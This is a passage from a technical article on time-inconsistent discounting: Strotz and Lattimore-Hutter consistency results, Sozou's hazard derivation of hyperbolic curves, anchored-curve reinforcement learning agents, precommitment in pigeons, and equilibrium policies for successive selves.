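The agent switches because the hyperbolic ratio falls as the 60 points draw near, from 5/6 on day 0 to 2/3 on day 3 and 1/2 on day 4. It would make the same switch between day 0 and day 4 for any smaller reward between 50 and 83 points. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) note in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that the ratio keeps rising at longer delays and reaches 10/11 at nine days. A smaller reward above 83 points can therefore also produce a reversal if the agent plans early enough. The quasi-hyperbolic ratio changes only once, between delays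 of 0 and 1, so an agent with that curve breaks a plan only when the smaller reward is available at once.

Strotz's proof concerns a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time. Under the best plan, a little more consumption would add the same discounted benefit on any date. A person who recalculates the best plan later will get the same answer only if the discount function falls at a constant percentage rate. For the hyperbolic agent, the rate at a delay of t days is 1/(1 + t) per day, which falls from 100% at no delay to 20% at four days.

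Strotz saw nothing "patently irrational" in someone whose best plan changes, as long as the person takes possible changes into account. He supposed that most people are born with discount functions that give extra weight to the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as if their discount rate were constant.

### Weights that change with the agent's age

Strotz's theorem is about a single curve that slides along with the agent. The computer scientists Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter let the weights change in any way as the agent gets older. A child may plan only a few months ahead, for example, while an adult thinks about retirement. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, write d^k_t for the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward on date t. They prove that the agent is time consistent in every environment if and only if,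 for each step k, there is a positive number α_k such that

d^k_t = α_k × d^1_t for every date t from k onwards.

The weights at each age must therefore be the first set of weights, without the dates that have passed, multiplied by a constant. On day 0 the exponential agent gives days 4 and 5 weights of 1/16 and 1/32. On day 4 it gives them weights of 1 and 1/2, which are 16 times as large. The hyperbolic agent starts with 1/5 and 1/6. Multiplying both by 5 gives 1 and 5/6, but its weights on day 4 are 1 and 1/2.

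Rescaled weights are enough for consistency, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies the value of every plan by that number and so keeps the plans in the same order. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes the corresponding fact about policies, that a policy's values at different times are proportional under exponential discounting but not in general.

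To prove the converse, suppose that the weights at step k are not a rescaling of those at step 1. Then for some pair of dates, the ratio of the later date's weight to the earlier date's differs between the two steps. Lattimore and Hutter let the agent choose between a reward of r on the earlier date and a reward of 1 on the later date, with r halfway between the two ratios. The agent prefers one reward at step 1 and the other at step k, so it is inconsistent. For the hyperbolic agent choosing between rewards on days 4 and 5, the ratio is 5/6 on day 0 and 1/2 on day 4, so r is 2/3. If this agent could have 67 points on day 4 or 100 on day 5, it would plan on day 0 to wait, but take the 67 on day 4. Dates with a weight of zero need a separate argument. If a date had no weight at one step and some weight at another, the agent would be indifferent between a reward on that date and nothing at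 the first of these steps, but not at the second.

Strotz's theorem follows as a special case. With a sliding curve, tomorrow's weights are today's weights moved one day later. If they are also a rescaling of today's weights, each weight must be the same multiple of the one before it, so the curve is exponential. Drouhin proves a similar result in continuous time, showing that the agent is consistent if and only if the function that gives the benefit of consumption is the product of two factors, one depending on the date of decision and the other on the date and amount of consumption.

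A consistent agent can therefore have weights of any shape, provided it attaches them to dates. Moghimi and colleagues build learning agents this way, with hyperbolic weights always measured from time zero. Such an agent has to keep track of time, because the best action in a given state can depend on how many steps have passed. Lattimore and Hutter discuss another example, power discounting, which gives date t a weight of t^−β, with β greater than 1. If β is 2, a reward at step 2 has a quarter of the weight of one at step 1, but a reward at step 11 has 83% of the weight of one at step 10. The agent becomes more patient with age and never changes its plan. *Generalised Discount Functions* (2017) tested exponential, hyperbolic and power discounting in a simulated agent, which behaved as the theory predicts.

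Giving up time invariance has odd consequences, however. On day 0, the anchored hyperbolic agent in the table prefers 60 points at once to 100 points a day later, but on day 4 it does not. Its patience depends on when its clock started, so two copies started on different days could disagree about the same pair of rewards.

Millner and Heal show that a group faces the same trade-off. Suppose a couple shares every reward and decides by averaging their valuations, and one partner discounts with γ = 0.9 and the other with γ = 0.2. On day 0 they value 60 points on day 4 at 19.7 and 100 points on day 5 at 29.5, so they plan to wait. On day 4 they compare 60 with 55 and take the 60, although neither partner has changed their mind. To keep the couple consistent, the weight on each partner's valuation would have to be multiplied by that partner's γ every day. By day 4 the patient partner would have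 99.8% of the weight. The couple's decisions would then depend on how many days had passed since day 0, although neither partner's own preferences do.

### A fixed end date and a rolling window

Some artificial agents count every reward up to some limit in full and ignore the rest, instead of discounting gradually. Their consistency depends on whether the limit moves. An agent with a fixed end date gives a weight of 1 to every date up to and including that one and 0 to every later date. These weights never change, so the agent is consistent. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) uses agents with a fixed lifetime for this reason. However, someone has to know the lifetime in advance.

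An agent with a rolling window always looks the same number of steps ahead. Suppose the window covers the day of choice and the next four days. On day 0, the 60 points on day 4 are inside the window and the 100 points on day 5 are outside it, so the agent plans to take the 60. On day 1, both rewards are inside the window, so the agent plans to wait for the 100. Like the hyperbolic agent, it has changed its plan without learning anything, but in the opposite direction.

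Lattimore and Hutter show how badly this can go with a window of two steps, the current one and the next. At each step the agent can either collect a reward and earn nothing afterwards, or move on and receive nothing for that step. The reward rises from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on.

At the first step, the agent can see 1/2 now and 2/3 at the next step. It gives both full weight, so it moves on, intending to collect the 2/3. At the second step, it compares 2/3 now with 3/4 at the next step and moves on again. The same thing happens at every later step. The agent always plans to collect at the next step, so it never earns anything.

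An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 does much better in this environment. At the first step, it values collecting immediately at 0.5, waiting until the second step at 0.6, waiting until the third at 0.608 and waiting until the fourth at 0.583. It plans to stop at the third step, and does so, collecting 3/4. An agent with a fixed lifetime of ten steps waits until the tenth and collects 10/11.

The agent with the two-step window is naive, meaning it plans as if its later preferences will match its present ones. It could avoid the loss by predicting its own later choices, as it would in the game between successive selves that Lattimore and Hutter also analyse. Inconsistency is not always this harmful, since the sliding hyperbolic agent with k = 1 would collect the 1/2 at the first step. Many game-playing programs have a rolling window because they search a fixed number of moves ahead, but Lattimore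 and Hutter think serious inconsistency is rare in practice, presumably because few strategic games have rewards that keep growing like this.

### How much a small inconsistency can cost

Lattimore and Hutter measure the loss from inconsistency as regret, which is the value of the agent's best plan minus the value of what it actually does when it replans at every step. Both values are calculated with the agent's weights at step 1. On day 0 the hyperbolic agent values its plan at 16.7 points and the reward it ends up with at 12, so its regret is 4.7 points. This measure uses the agent's initial preferences as the standard, although nothing makes them more correct than its later ones.

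For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that

regret ≤ ε + Δ(1, 2) + Δ(2, 3) + … + Δ(t − 1, t)

Here Δ(k, k + 1) is the total difference between the weights at step k and those at step k + 1, over all dates from k + 1 onwards. Step t is the first step from which the remaining rewards, using the weights at step 1, are worth at most ε on average, whatever policy the agent follows. With hyperbolic weights, which add up to infinity, such a step is certain to exist only if the environment's rewards eventually fade.

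Rescaling the weights at any later step does not change what the agent does, so it makes sense to make them as similar as possible from step to step before using the bound. In the running example, only days 4 and 5 carry rewards. If day 4 always keeps its original weight of 0.2, the hyperbolic agent's weight for day 5 falls gradually from 0.167 on day 0 to 0.1 on day 4. These changes add up to 0.067. The largest reward is 100 points, so the regret can be at most 6.7 points. The actual regret is 4.7 points.

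The bound implies that small errors in the weights can cause only small losses. For example, if a computer rounds the weights of an exponential agent slightly differently at each step, the possible loss is tiny. The same reasoning applies to an exponential agent that can look only N steps ahead, because dates have little weight when they enter its rolling window. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the whole future is worth at most 9. The bound on the regret is about 2 for N = 10, but only about 0.05 for N = 50. In the example with the growing rewards, by contrast, each new date enters the two-step window with full weight.

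Small departures can still add up, because the bound is a sum over steps. Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which the regret nearly reaches the bound. Suppose 100 future dates matter to the agent at the start. At each step, it ignores the current reward and gives full weight to every later date up to the last. From one step to the next, the weight of only one date changes, which is 1% of the initial total weight.

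The agent can start a stream of rewards at any step. Every stream ends on the same date, and streams that start later give slightly more reward per step. By waiting one more step, the agent gives up only the current reward, which it ignores, so it always prefers to start at the next step. It keeps postponing until the last date has passed and loses everything it had planned to collect. If its weights had changed in this way at only one step and stayed fixed afterwards, the bound would have limited the loss to about 1% of the initial total.

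## Hyperbolic curves that bring no change of plan

A hyperbolic discounter keeps its plans if it attaches its weights to fixed dates and never restarts the curve. This makes sense when waiting is risky. In 1998 Peter Sozou derived the hyperbolic curve from an agent's uncertainty about the risk of losing a reward before it arrives. By the same reasoning, the agent should stick to its plan, although many writers have concluded that preference reversal can be rational.

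### From risk to a hyperbola

Suppose an agent does not mind waiting, and discounts a reward only because some event might end the game first. The hazard rate λ is the chance of such an event per unit of time. A reward t days away then has a weight equal to the probability that the game lasts t days. If λ is constant and the agent knows it, that probability is

s(t) = e^(−λt)

If the hazard λ is known and constant, each further day of delay multiplies a reward's weight by e^(−λ). This is exponential discounting with γ = e^(−λ), so a γ of 0.5 corresponds to a hazard of about 0.69 per day.

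Now suppose that λ is constant but unknown. In Sozou's derivation, which Fedus and colleagues retrace, the agent starts with an exponential prior, meaning that it gives each possible hazard λ a probability density of (1/k)e^(−λ/k). Low hazards are the likeliest, and the average is k. To find the chance that the game lasts t days, the agent averages the survival curves for all possible hazards:

s(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

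This is the hyperbolic discount function, and k is now the hazard the agent expects at the start. The curve flattens because a high hazard usually ends the game early. If the game has lasted ten days, the hazard is probably low, so an eleventh day adds little risk.

Luhmann and Bixter (2014) draw the usual inference in their title, *Subjective Hazard Rates Rationalize “Irrational” Temporal Preferences*. Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, presents the curve as seemingly irrational behaviour that might be rational. Fedus and colleagues illustrate the idea with a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. As with the post-dated cheques, doubt about the promise can explain why people answer differently when both payments are a year away, but it gives them no reason to change their plan if the stranger turns up with the million.

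### Updating on survival

The agent in the running example can make the same calculation. Suppose that one unknown hazard threatens both rewards, with k = 1 per day, and that the agent is still in the game on day s. High hazards have become less likely, since they would probably have ended the game by now. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density of each λ by e^(−λs), the chance of surviving this long at that hazard. The result is another exponential distribution, with an average of

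k/(1 + ks)

The agent therefore discounts from day s along a flatter hyperbola, with k/(1 + ks) in place of k.

| Day s | Expected hazard | 60 points on day 4 | 100 points on day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 24 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 48 | 66.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 60 | 83.3 |

On day 4 the agent values the later reward at 100/1.2 = 83.3 points, so it waits. The 100 points are worth 1.39 times as much as the 60 on every day in the table. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proved that the condition for time consistency is that later weights are a rescaling of the first ones. The agent meets this condition because surviving to day s multiplies the weight of every later date by 1 + ks. The same holds for any prior, because the chance of lasting until date t, given survival to s, is always the initial chance of lasting until t divided by the initial chance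 of lasting until s.

The agent would reverse its preference only if it restarted the curve on day 4, as if it had learned nothing from surviving four days. That would be a mistake by its own standards. Under this prior, five in six games that reach day 4 also reach day 5, so an agent that takes the 60 points loses 23.3 points on average.

Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, made this point ten years before the experiment with students in British Columbia, and credited Sozou and Omar Azfar with recognising that choices stay consistent in their models. Halevy's more general theorem concerns an agent that maximises expected utility, updates by Bayes' rule and may also dislike waiting for its own sake. Such an agent is time consistent if and only if its pure dislike of waiting is exponential, whatever the risks. Its overall impatience declines with delay if and only if the hazard it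 expects declines.

One of Halevy's examples produces the quasi-hyperbolic curve. Suppose half of all promises are empty, and the agent also discounts by a factor of 0.9 per day. An immediate reward has a weight of 1, and a reward promised in t days has a weight of 0.5 × 0.9^t, which is the quasi-hyperbolic function with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. If the choice is between 60 points now and 100 tomorrow, the agent takes the 60. If the same rewards are promised for days 4 and 5, it plans to wait for the 100. If the 60 points are there on day 4, the agent knows the promise was good, so it now values the 100 points at 90 and keeps its plan.

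In 2005 the economists Dasgupta and Maskin went further in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, arguing that Sozou's model predicts the opposite of preference reversal. They imagine someone who decides in February to spend seven hours on a tax return on 1 April rather than eight hours on 15 April. Many people would put the work off when April came. But someone who discounts the task because it might go away, for example because Congress might repeal the tax, should be "even more resolved" to do it on 1 April if it hasn't gone away by late March.

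This claim is too strong if a single event would cancel both options. In February, the person already plans for what they will believe on reaching 1 April, so the ratio between the options stays the same, as in the table. Dasgupta and Maskin would be right if each option could disappear separately at the same unknown rate. If the 60 and the 100 points had each survived four days of separate risk, the agent would have eight days of evidence, so its expected hazard would be 1/9 and it would value the 100 points at 90 instead of 83.3.

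### When the hazard changes or survival is no evidence

Sozou's curve depends on the hazard staying the same. If the environment instead draws a new λ from the same prior every day, the chance of surviving any one day is still 1/(1 + k), but surviving one day is no evidence about the next. The chance of surviving t days is then 1/(1 + k)^t. With k = 1 this is 0.5^t, the discount function of the exponential agent in the running example. In both cases 100 points tomorrow are worth 50, but 100 points on day 5 are worth 16.7 if the hazard persists and 3.1 if it changes daily. In the environments that Fedus and colleagues describe, the hazard is drawn once at the start of each episode and persists.

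An agent can also have a hyperbolic curve when it has nothing to learn about the hazard. If it knew from the start that the hazard on day t would be 1/(1 + t), it would calculate the same survival probabilities and make the same plan. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that a hazard that simply falls with time gives an agent no reason to change its mind about a choice between rewards on two fixed dates.

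Halevy argues that a person's expected risk of death can fall over time, even though mortality rises with age after childhood, because people do not know how frail they are. Each year that someone survives is evidence that they are less frail than they might have been, and this can lower the expected risk faster than ageing raises it. Halevy assumes that a person's risk of death is their frailty multiplied by e^(bt), where b is the rate of ageing. If the prior over frailty is exponential, the expected hazard falls as long as b is below the mean of that prior.

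Survival does not keep a planner consistent if the uncertainty is about something other than a hazard. The economist Martin Weitzman averaged over an unknown discount rate to argue that governments should discount distant costs and benefits at lower rates. The mathematics resembles Sozou's, but the passing of four days provides no evidence about which discount rate is correct. A planner that averages over the possible rates in the same way on day 4 as on day 0 will therefore be inconsistent, as Halevy notes, citing Azfar. If its uncertainty about the rate has the exponential form with k = 1, the planner plans to wait for the 100 points but then takes the 60.

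An agent with no record of elapsed time has a similar problem even when the hazard is real. It cannot tell whether it has survived four days or none, so on day 4 it applies its original prior again. The reversal comes from this missing information and would disappear if the agent had a clock.

### Rewards that might come early

Uncertainty about when a reward will come can make an agent switch towards the smaller reward. An agent that discounts exponentially keeps its plan as long as neither reward could have arrived yet. Dasgupta and Maskin consider rewards that might arrive early, so the agent learns something about their timing from each day without one.

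Dasgupta and Maskin give the example of a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries have more calories but will probably ripen later, and either crop might ripen early. Crows might also eat the fruit at any moment, which is why the bird discounts. As the days pass and nothing ripens, both crops become less likely to ripen early. This matters more for the blackberries, because ripening early would have brought a larger reward. They prove that if the bird is ever indifferent between the bushes, it prefers the blackberries before that moment and the raspberries after it.

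Suppose the agent in the running example discounts with γ = 0.5, and each reward may arrive early, with a probability of ten percentage points per day, spread evenly. The 60 points then have a 40% chance of arriving before day 4, and the 100 points a 50% chance of arriving before day 5. If the agent must choose one reward to wait for, on day 0 it values the 60 points at 10.4 and the 100 points at 15.5. If neither has arrived by day 3, the values are 31.9 and 33.3. If the 60 points then arrive on day 4 and the 100 points are still to come, the 100 points are worth only 53.7, so the agent now prefers the 60. Without the chance of early arrival, it would have preferred the 60 points from day 0 on.

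The agent gains from the switch, even though it looks impulsive. A bird free to move between the bushes would plan to start with the blackberries and switch to the raspberries if nothing had ripened by a certain time. It would not give up anything to have that second option removed.

The bird becomes inconsistent only if it follows the same urge in conditions that the urge does not suit. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution has shaped animals' preferences for typical conditions, in which food may come early. In a laboratory, where the grain comes exactly on schedule, a pigeon may still feel the urge to switch and do worse by following it. Consistent with this account, some pigeons learn with practice to peck a key that disables the later choice.

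The argument needs assumptions about how likely each reward is to come early. If only the smaller reward could come early, it would become less attractive as time passed without it arriving. Dasgupta and Maskin acknowledge that a proper test would have to examine the choices a species typically faces.

### Agents that keep track of elapsed time

A designer who wants a hyperbolic agent that keeps its plans can fix the curve to a start date, whether or not there is any hazard. The Bellman equation then works again, with a discount factor that depends on the step:

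V_t(s) = max E[ r + (d(t + 1)/d(t)) × V_{t+1}(s′) ]

The maximum is over the available actions. With k = 1, the factor between day t and the next day is (1 + t)/(2 + t). Working backwards from day 5 gives the 100 points a value of 83.3 on day 4, 66.7 on day 3, 50 on day 2, 33.3 on day 1 and 16.7 on day 0. These are the values of the agent that updates on survival. The drawback is that the agent needs a separate value for each combination of state and step.

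*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) derives the equivalent equation for continuous time and solves it with neural networks. In one simulation, an agent can move along a line towards a small reward nearby or a large one further away. It first goes to the small reward and stays there for a while, then leaves for the large one as the expected risk of termination falls. The paper calls this a preference reversal, but the agent's policy includes the move from the start. The agent also becomes more patient, whereas the hyperbolic agent in the running example becomes impatient.

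In February 2026, Moghimi and colleagues extended this approach to risk-sensitive agents. Their agent learns the whole distribution of possible returns instead of just the average. Besides the state of the environment, it tracks the time step and a "stock", a rescaled total of the rewards so far. It needs the stock because a gamble that is too risky for an agent with nothing may be acceptable for one that has already collected a lot. Moghimi and colleagues prove that, for tasks of known length, working backwards from the end gives the best policy by the agent's initial preferences.

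Risk and discounting interact in ways that are hard to guess. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid commits to one of six targets, which differ in distance and risk. A risk-neutral agent chooses the second-nearest target under exponential discounting with γ = 0.8 and the nearest under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1. A strongly risk-averse agent chooses the fourth-nearest under exponential discounting and the farthest under hyperbolic. The hyperbolic curve is steeper at short delays and flatter at long ones, so under it the first agent chooses the nearby gamble and the second chooses the distant, nearly safe reward.

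For larger problems, the agent approximates the hyperbola by a weighted average of exponential curves with different discount factors. After t steps, it multiplies the weight on each factor γ by γ^t and rescales the weights to add up to 1. This is the same calculation as updating on survival, since γ^t is the chance of surviving t steps if γ is the chance of surviving each step.

Moghimi and colleagues tested this agent, without risk aversion, on 50 Atari video games. They mainly compared it with an agent that used the same hyperbolic curve but ignored elapsed time and restarted its weights at every step. The agent with the anchored curve scored higher in 39 games, with an average improvement of 40%. Some of that advantage might have come from receiving the time step as an input, so they also tested an agent that received it but still restarted its weights. The average improvement over that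 agent was 16%.

| Compared agent | Sees elapsed time | Games in which the anchored agent scored higher | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, restarts its weights | No | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
| Hyperbolic, restarts its weights | Yes | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
| Several discount factors, acts on the largest | No | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | No | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |

Each result rests on three training runs per game. The second row is the fairest test of anchoring, but even there the two agents differ in patience as well as consistency. These experiments used k = 0.05, which gives the exact hyperbola a one-step factor of 0.952 at the start and 0.995 after 200 steps. The anchored agent therefore grows more patient as a game goes on, while the other starts again at 0.952 at every step. Because the score was the total undiscounted reward, greater patience could have raised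 it even if changes of plan did no harm. The agent that always acted on its largest discount factor was patient throughout and still scored lower in 36 games. This is some evidence against that explanation, though that agent could not see the clock.

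## Planning around one's own later preferences

A hyperbolic agent that restarts its curve will prefer the 100 points on day 0 and the 60 points on day 4. What it can do about this depends on whether it sees the change coming. In 1955 Strotz distinguished three kinds of agent with changing preferences, and Huang and Nguyen-Huu (2015), in *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience*, still use his classification:

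- A naive agent plans as if its later preferences will match its present ones, and makes a new plan at every moment.
- A precommitted agent makes one plan and binds itself to it, for example by signing a contract.
- A sophisticated agent predicts its later preferences correctly and picks the best plan that it will actually carry out.

### The three agents in the running example

On day 0 the naive agent plans to wait for the 100 points, which it values at 16.7. It does nothing to protect this plan because it expects to have the same preference on day 4, but on day 4 it takes the 60 points instead.

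The sophisticated agent knows on day 0 that it will take the 60 points if they are available. On day 0 it values that outcome at 12 and the later 100 points at 16.7, so it would give up as much as 4.7 points that day to remove the earlier option. If it can do so, it becomes a precommitted agent and gets the 100 points. If it can't, it takes the 60 like the naive agent, but isn't surprised by its choice.

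The most the agent would pay for the commitment changes as the rewards draw near. It is 5 points on days 1 and 2, 3.3 on day 3, and nothing from the middle of day 3, when the agent starts to prefer the 60. By day 4 the agent would pay up to 10 points to get the earlier option back, so the commitment has to be hard to undo. A penalty of more than 10 points for taking the 60 would also work, and the agent would never have to pay it. Even a sophisticated agent puts off buying such a device, because a price paid tomorrow weighs less than the same price paid today. If the device costs 4 points on any day, the agent buys it on day 2, the last day it is willing to pay that much.

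An exponential agent wouldn't give up any reward to restrict its later choices, because its preferences don't change as time passes. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a time-consistent agent gets the same value from naive planning, commitment and sophisticated planning. Removing one of its own options can't help such an agent unless the removal changes what someone else does.

Foresight can help even when the agent cannot buy a commitment device. Suppose on day 0 the agent could instead take 14 points immediately. The naive agent turns them down, expecting something worth 16.7, and ends up with a reward it valued at 12. The sophisticated agent foresees this outcome and takes the 14 points.

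A naive agent can lose far more if it can postpone something repeatedly. Huang and Nguyen-Huu describe a smoker for whom quitting gets harder as time passes. Suppose the effort required rises by 65% a year and the smoker discounts with d(t) = 1/(1 + t), where t is in years. If quitting today takes 1 unit of effort, quitting in a year takes 1.65 units, which the smoker values today at 0.825. The smoker therefore plans to quit in a year, makes the same comparison a year later, and so never quits.

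### Animals that remove their own options

In 1972 Rachlin and Green gave pigeons a choice between immediate access to grain for 2 seconds and access for 4 seconds after a 4-second delay. The birds always took the smaller reward. The experimenters then added an earlier choice between two waits of equal length, one leading to the same pair of options and the other to the larger reward alone. When the waits were short, the birds chose the one that kept both options and then took the smaller reward, but when the waits were long, they chose the one that led only to the larger reward.

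Ainslie's 1974 experiment, *Impulse Control in Pigeons*, tested whether birds would make an extra response just to remove a temptation. Ten pigeons could peck a lit key for a small amount of food at once, or refrain from pecking and get a larger amount later. Most pecked on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then lit the key in a different colour earlier in the trial. Pecking it then gave no food but stopped the small reward from being offered later. Three birds learned to make this early peck consistently, and so made themselves wait for the larger reward. They stopped when the early peck no longer removed the small reward, so they had not been pecking just because they liked the colour.

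In *Annotated Bibliography*, Ainslie calls the learning robust in the birds that managed it and concludes that they were motivated to forestall their own future behaviour. Rats learned to use similar devices in a 1983 experiment by Deluty and colleagues. An exponential agent would have no use for such a device, and a naive hyperbolic agent would see no need for one, so the results count against both as models of these animals.

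However, the birds may not have foreseen their own preferences. Over many trials, they could learn that an early peck led to the larger reward and that not pecking early led to the smaller one. At the time of the early peck, the larger reward was worth more to them, so ordinary learning from consequences could have strengthened the peck. A bird that learns in this way behaves like a sophisticated agent in a situation it knows well, but may have no idea what it will want in a new one. Seven of the ten birds did not learn to peck early. Learning to precommit is also difficult for simulated agents. According to *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making* (2010), most models of hyperbolic discounting cannot do it. In *Don't Let Me Do That!* (2012), Kurth-Nelson and Redish favour an explanation that uses several discount rates at once.

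In both experiments of *Restricting Temptations*, participants chose the larger, later reward more often when they could precommit than when they had to rely on willpower. Those with the weakest willpower were more likely to benefit from precommitment. Still, Ainslie thinks direct precommitment is of limited use in everyday life and puts more weight on personal rules, which need no outside device.

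### A game between successive selves

An agent that cannot commit to its future actions has to plan around what it will do later. Lattimore and Hutter treat this as a game with one player for each time step. Each player chooses only the action for its own step and judges the whole outcome by the discount weights the agent has at that step.

In their example, the agent at step 1 weights rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, it weights rewards at steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1. These weights keep the game small, though they are not realistic discount curves. The agent can stop at step 1 and collect 4, or continue to another choice at step 2.

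| Path | Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| Go on, then take the early reward | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Go on, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

Backward induction solves the game from the end. At step 2 the agent would take the early reward, because it values that at 9 and waiting at only 6. At step 1, going on is therefore worth 5, so the agent stops for 8. A naive agent would go on expecting 9 and get 5, while an agent that could commit to waiting would get the 9.

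The result is an equilibrium policy, in which none of the successive selves can gain by changing its own action while the others keep to theirs. Game theorists call it subgame perfect because this must also hold in situations that the policy never reaches. In a game with a last step, backward induction always finds such a policy. Lattimore and Hutter prove that one also exists in games without a last step. They solve versions of the game cut off after more and more steps, then show that some sequence of these solutions converges to an equilibrium policy for the full game. The proof requires a finite number of possible actions and observations at each step, and rewards that matter less and less in the distant future.

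No choice of fixed discount weights can reproduce this behaviour in general. Suppose the early reward at step 2 is 1 instead of 3. The agent will now wait at step 2, so at step 1 it continues and takes the path worth 9. Lowering the early reward has made the path more attractive. This can't happen with an ordinary maximiser that has fixed weights, because a smaller reward can't raise the value of its best plan.

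A game can also have several equilibria that give different results. Lattimore and Hutter's example with the two-step window, where the reward for collecting grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on, has exactly two. In one, the agent would collect at any odd step, and in the other at any even step. If the next self will collect, the present self does better to wait for the larger reward. If the next self will wait, any later reward is outside the window, so the present self collects at once. The agent ends up with 1/2 under one policy and 2/3 under the other.

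Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self could choose the equilibrium that gives 2/3, since it moves first. But by the same reasoning, the second self would prefer to switch to the other equilibrium, in which the third self collects 3/4. If every self can choose again, the agent postpones forever, just as the naive agent did. The theory therefore needs a reason for later selves to accept an earlier self's choice of equilibrium. Lattimore and Hutter see this problem as another reason to build agents with time-consistent discounting.

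### When foresight makes things worse

Predicting one's own weakness can also be a reason to give in early. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin showed this in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) with the example of a person who discounts quasi-hyperbolically, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. The person can see a free film on only one of the next four Saturdays, and the films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order.

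The naive person waits in weeks 1 and 2, because half of 13 is more than 3 or 5. In week 3, that week's film is worth 8 and the last one only 6.5, so the person goes. The sophisticated person foresees this. In week 2, waiting would mean seeing the film worth 8, which counts for only 4, so the person would take the 5. In week 1, waiting therefore means getting the 5, which counts for only 2.5, so the person sees the worst film, worth 3.

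Foresight helps when the cost is immediate and the reward comes later. Suppose the person has to miss one of the four films to write a report.

| Task | No present bias (β = 1) | Naive, β = 0.5 | Sophisticated, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| See one film | Gains 13 | Gains 8 | Gains 3 |
| Miss one film | Loses 3 | Loses 13 | Loses 5 |

The naive person always plans to write the report next week and ends up missing the best film. The sophisticated person knows in week 2 that waiting would mean missing the best film, so they write the report then.

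In *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014), Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren asked how bad such delays can get. They represented a task as a graph whose nodes are stages and whose links are steps, each requiring some effort. A naive agent counts the effort of the next step in full and multiplies the effort of all later steps by β. It starts on the route that seems to require the least effort and replans at every node. Kleinberg and Oren compared the agent's total effort with the least that could complete the task.

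Suppose finishing a task costs 1 today and 50% more with each stage of delay, while moving to the next stage is free. With β = 0.5, finishing at the next stage seems to the agent to cost only 0.75, so it moves on. It faces the same comparison at every stage, and after ten delays the task costs 58 times as much as at the start. The excess cost can therefore grow exponentially with the number of stages. Kleinberg and Oren proved that whenever this happens, the graph contains a large version of the same pattern, in which many successive stages each offer a way to finish.

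Sophisticated agents do much better in this model. Kleinberg, Oren and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that such agents never incur more than 1/β times the cost of the least costly route, or twice that cost for β = 0.5. To see why, suppose the bound holds from every later stage. Taking the first step of the least costly route then seems to cost no more than that route really does, because the factor β cancels any later excess. Whatever the agent chooses must seem to cost no more than this, and its real cost is at most 1/β times its apparent cost. In the example with rising costs, a sophisticated agent with a deadline incurs a cost of at most 1.5.

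This guarantee applies only to costs. With the same β of 0.5, the sophisticated filmgoer gets 3 out of a possible 13. So a designer who makes an inconsistent agent better at predicting its own future cannot assume that the agent will better satisfy its initial preferences.

### Learning an equilibrium policy

Cao and Wang (2026) point out in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* that most work on reinforcement learning with hyperbolic discounting computes the precommitted plan. The agents with anchored curves in the previous section are examples. An agent that keeps its sliding curve and cannot bind itself to a plan needs an equilibrium policy, and the usual methods for learning values have to change.

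One such method is policy iteration. The program estimates the value of each state under its current policy, switches to the actions that look best given those values, and repeats. With exponential discounting, no round can lower the value of any state, so the values rise towards the optimal ones, which are well defined before the program starts.

To find an equilibrium, the program must work out how each self values what the later selves will do, then replace each self's action with the best response to the later selves' actions. A round of these replacements can make earlier selves worse off. If the policy in the running example starts as "wait on day 4", it is worth 16.7 on day 0. The next round changes the action on day 4 to taking the 60, which raises the value on day 4 but lowers the value on day 0 to 12.

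Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency*, also stress that the equilibrium may not be known in advance, or may not exist, so they could not measure how far each round was from the equilibrium's value. Instead, they proved that the values from successive rounds get closer together exponentially fast, and therefore have a limit, and that this limit gives an equilibrium. Their result is for continuous time with a fixed end date and random disturbances that the agent's actions do not affect.

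The end date matters because the last self has no later selves to plan around. In a task with a fixed number of steps, the first round settles the last action, the second round settles the one before it, and so on. This amounts to backward induction. Without an end date, there is no last action to start from.

A program that learns a single action for each state, regardless of the date, may have no equilibrium to find. Suppose an agent loses 2 points each day that begins with a chore unfinished, and a further 4 points on the day it does the chore. It counts today's losses in full and all later losses at half. If tomorrow's self is sure to do the chore, today's self loses 6 points by doing it and 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5 by leaving it, so today's self leaves it. If no later self will ever do the chore, the loss from leaving it grows without limit, so today's self does it. Neither always doing the chore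 nor always leaving it is therefore an equilibrium. Doing the chore with a probability of one half each day is an equilibrium, because the expected future loss is then 8 points and leaving the chore today loses 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6, the same as doing it.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that an equilibrium without randomness exists, but their policies can depend on the whole history, including the date. In this example, the agent could be ready to do the chore every second day.

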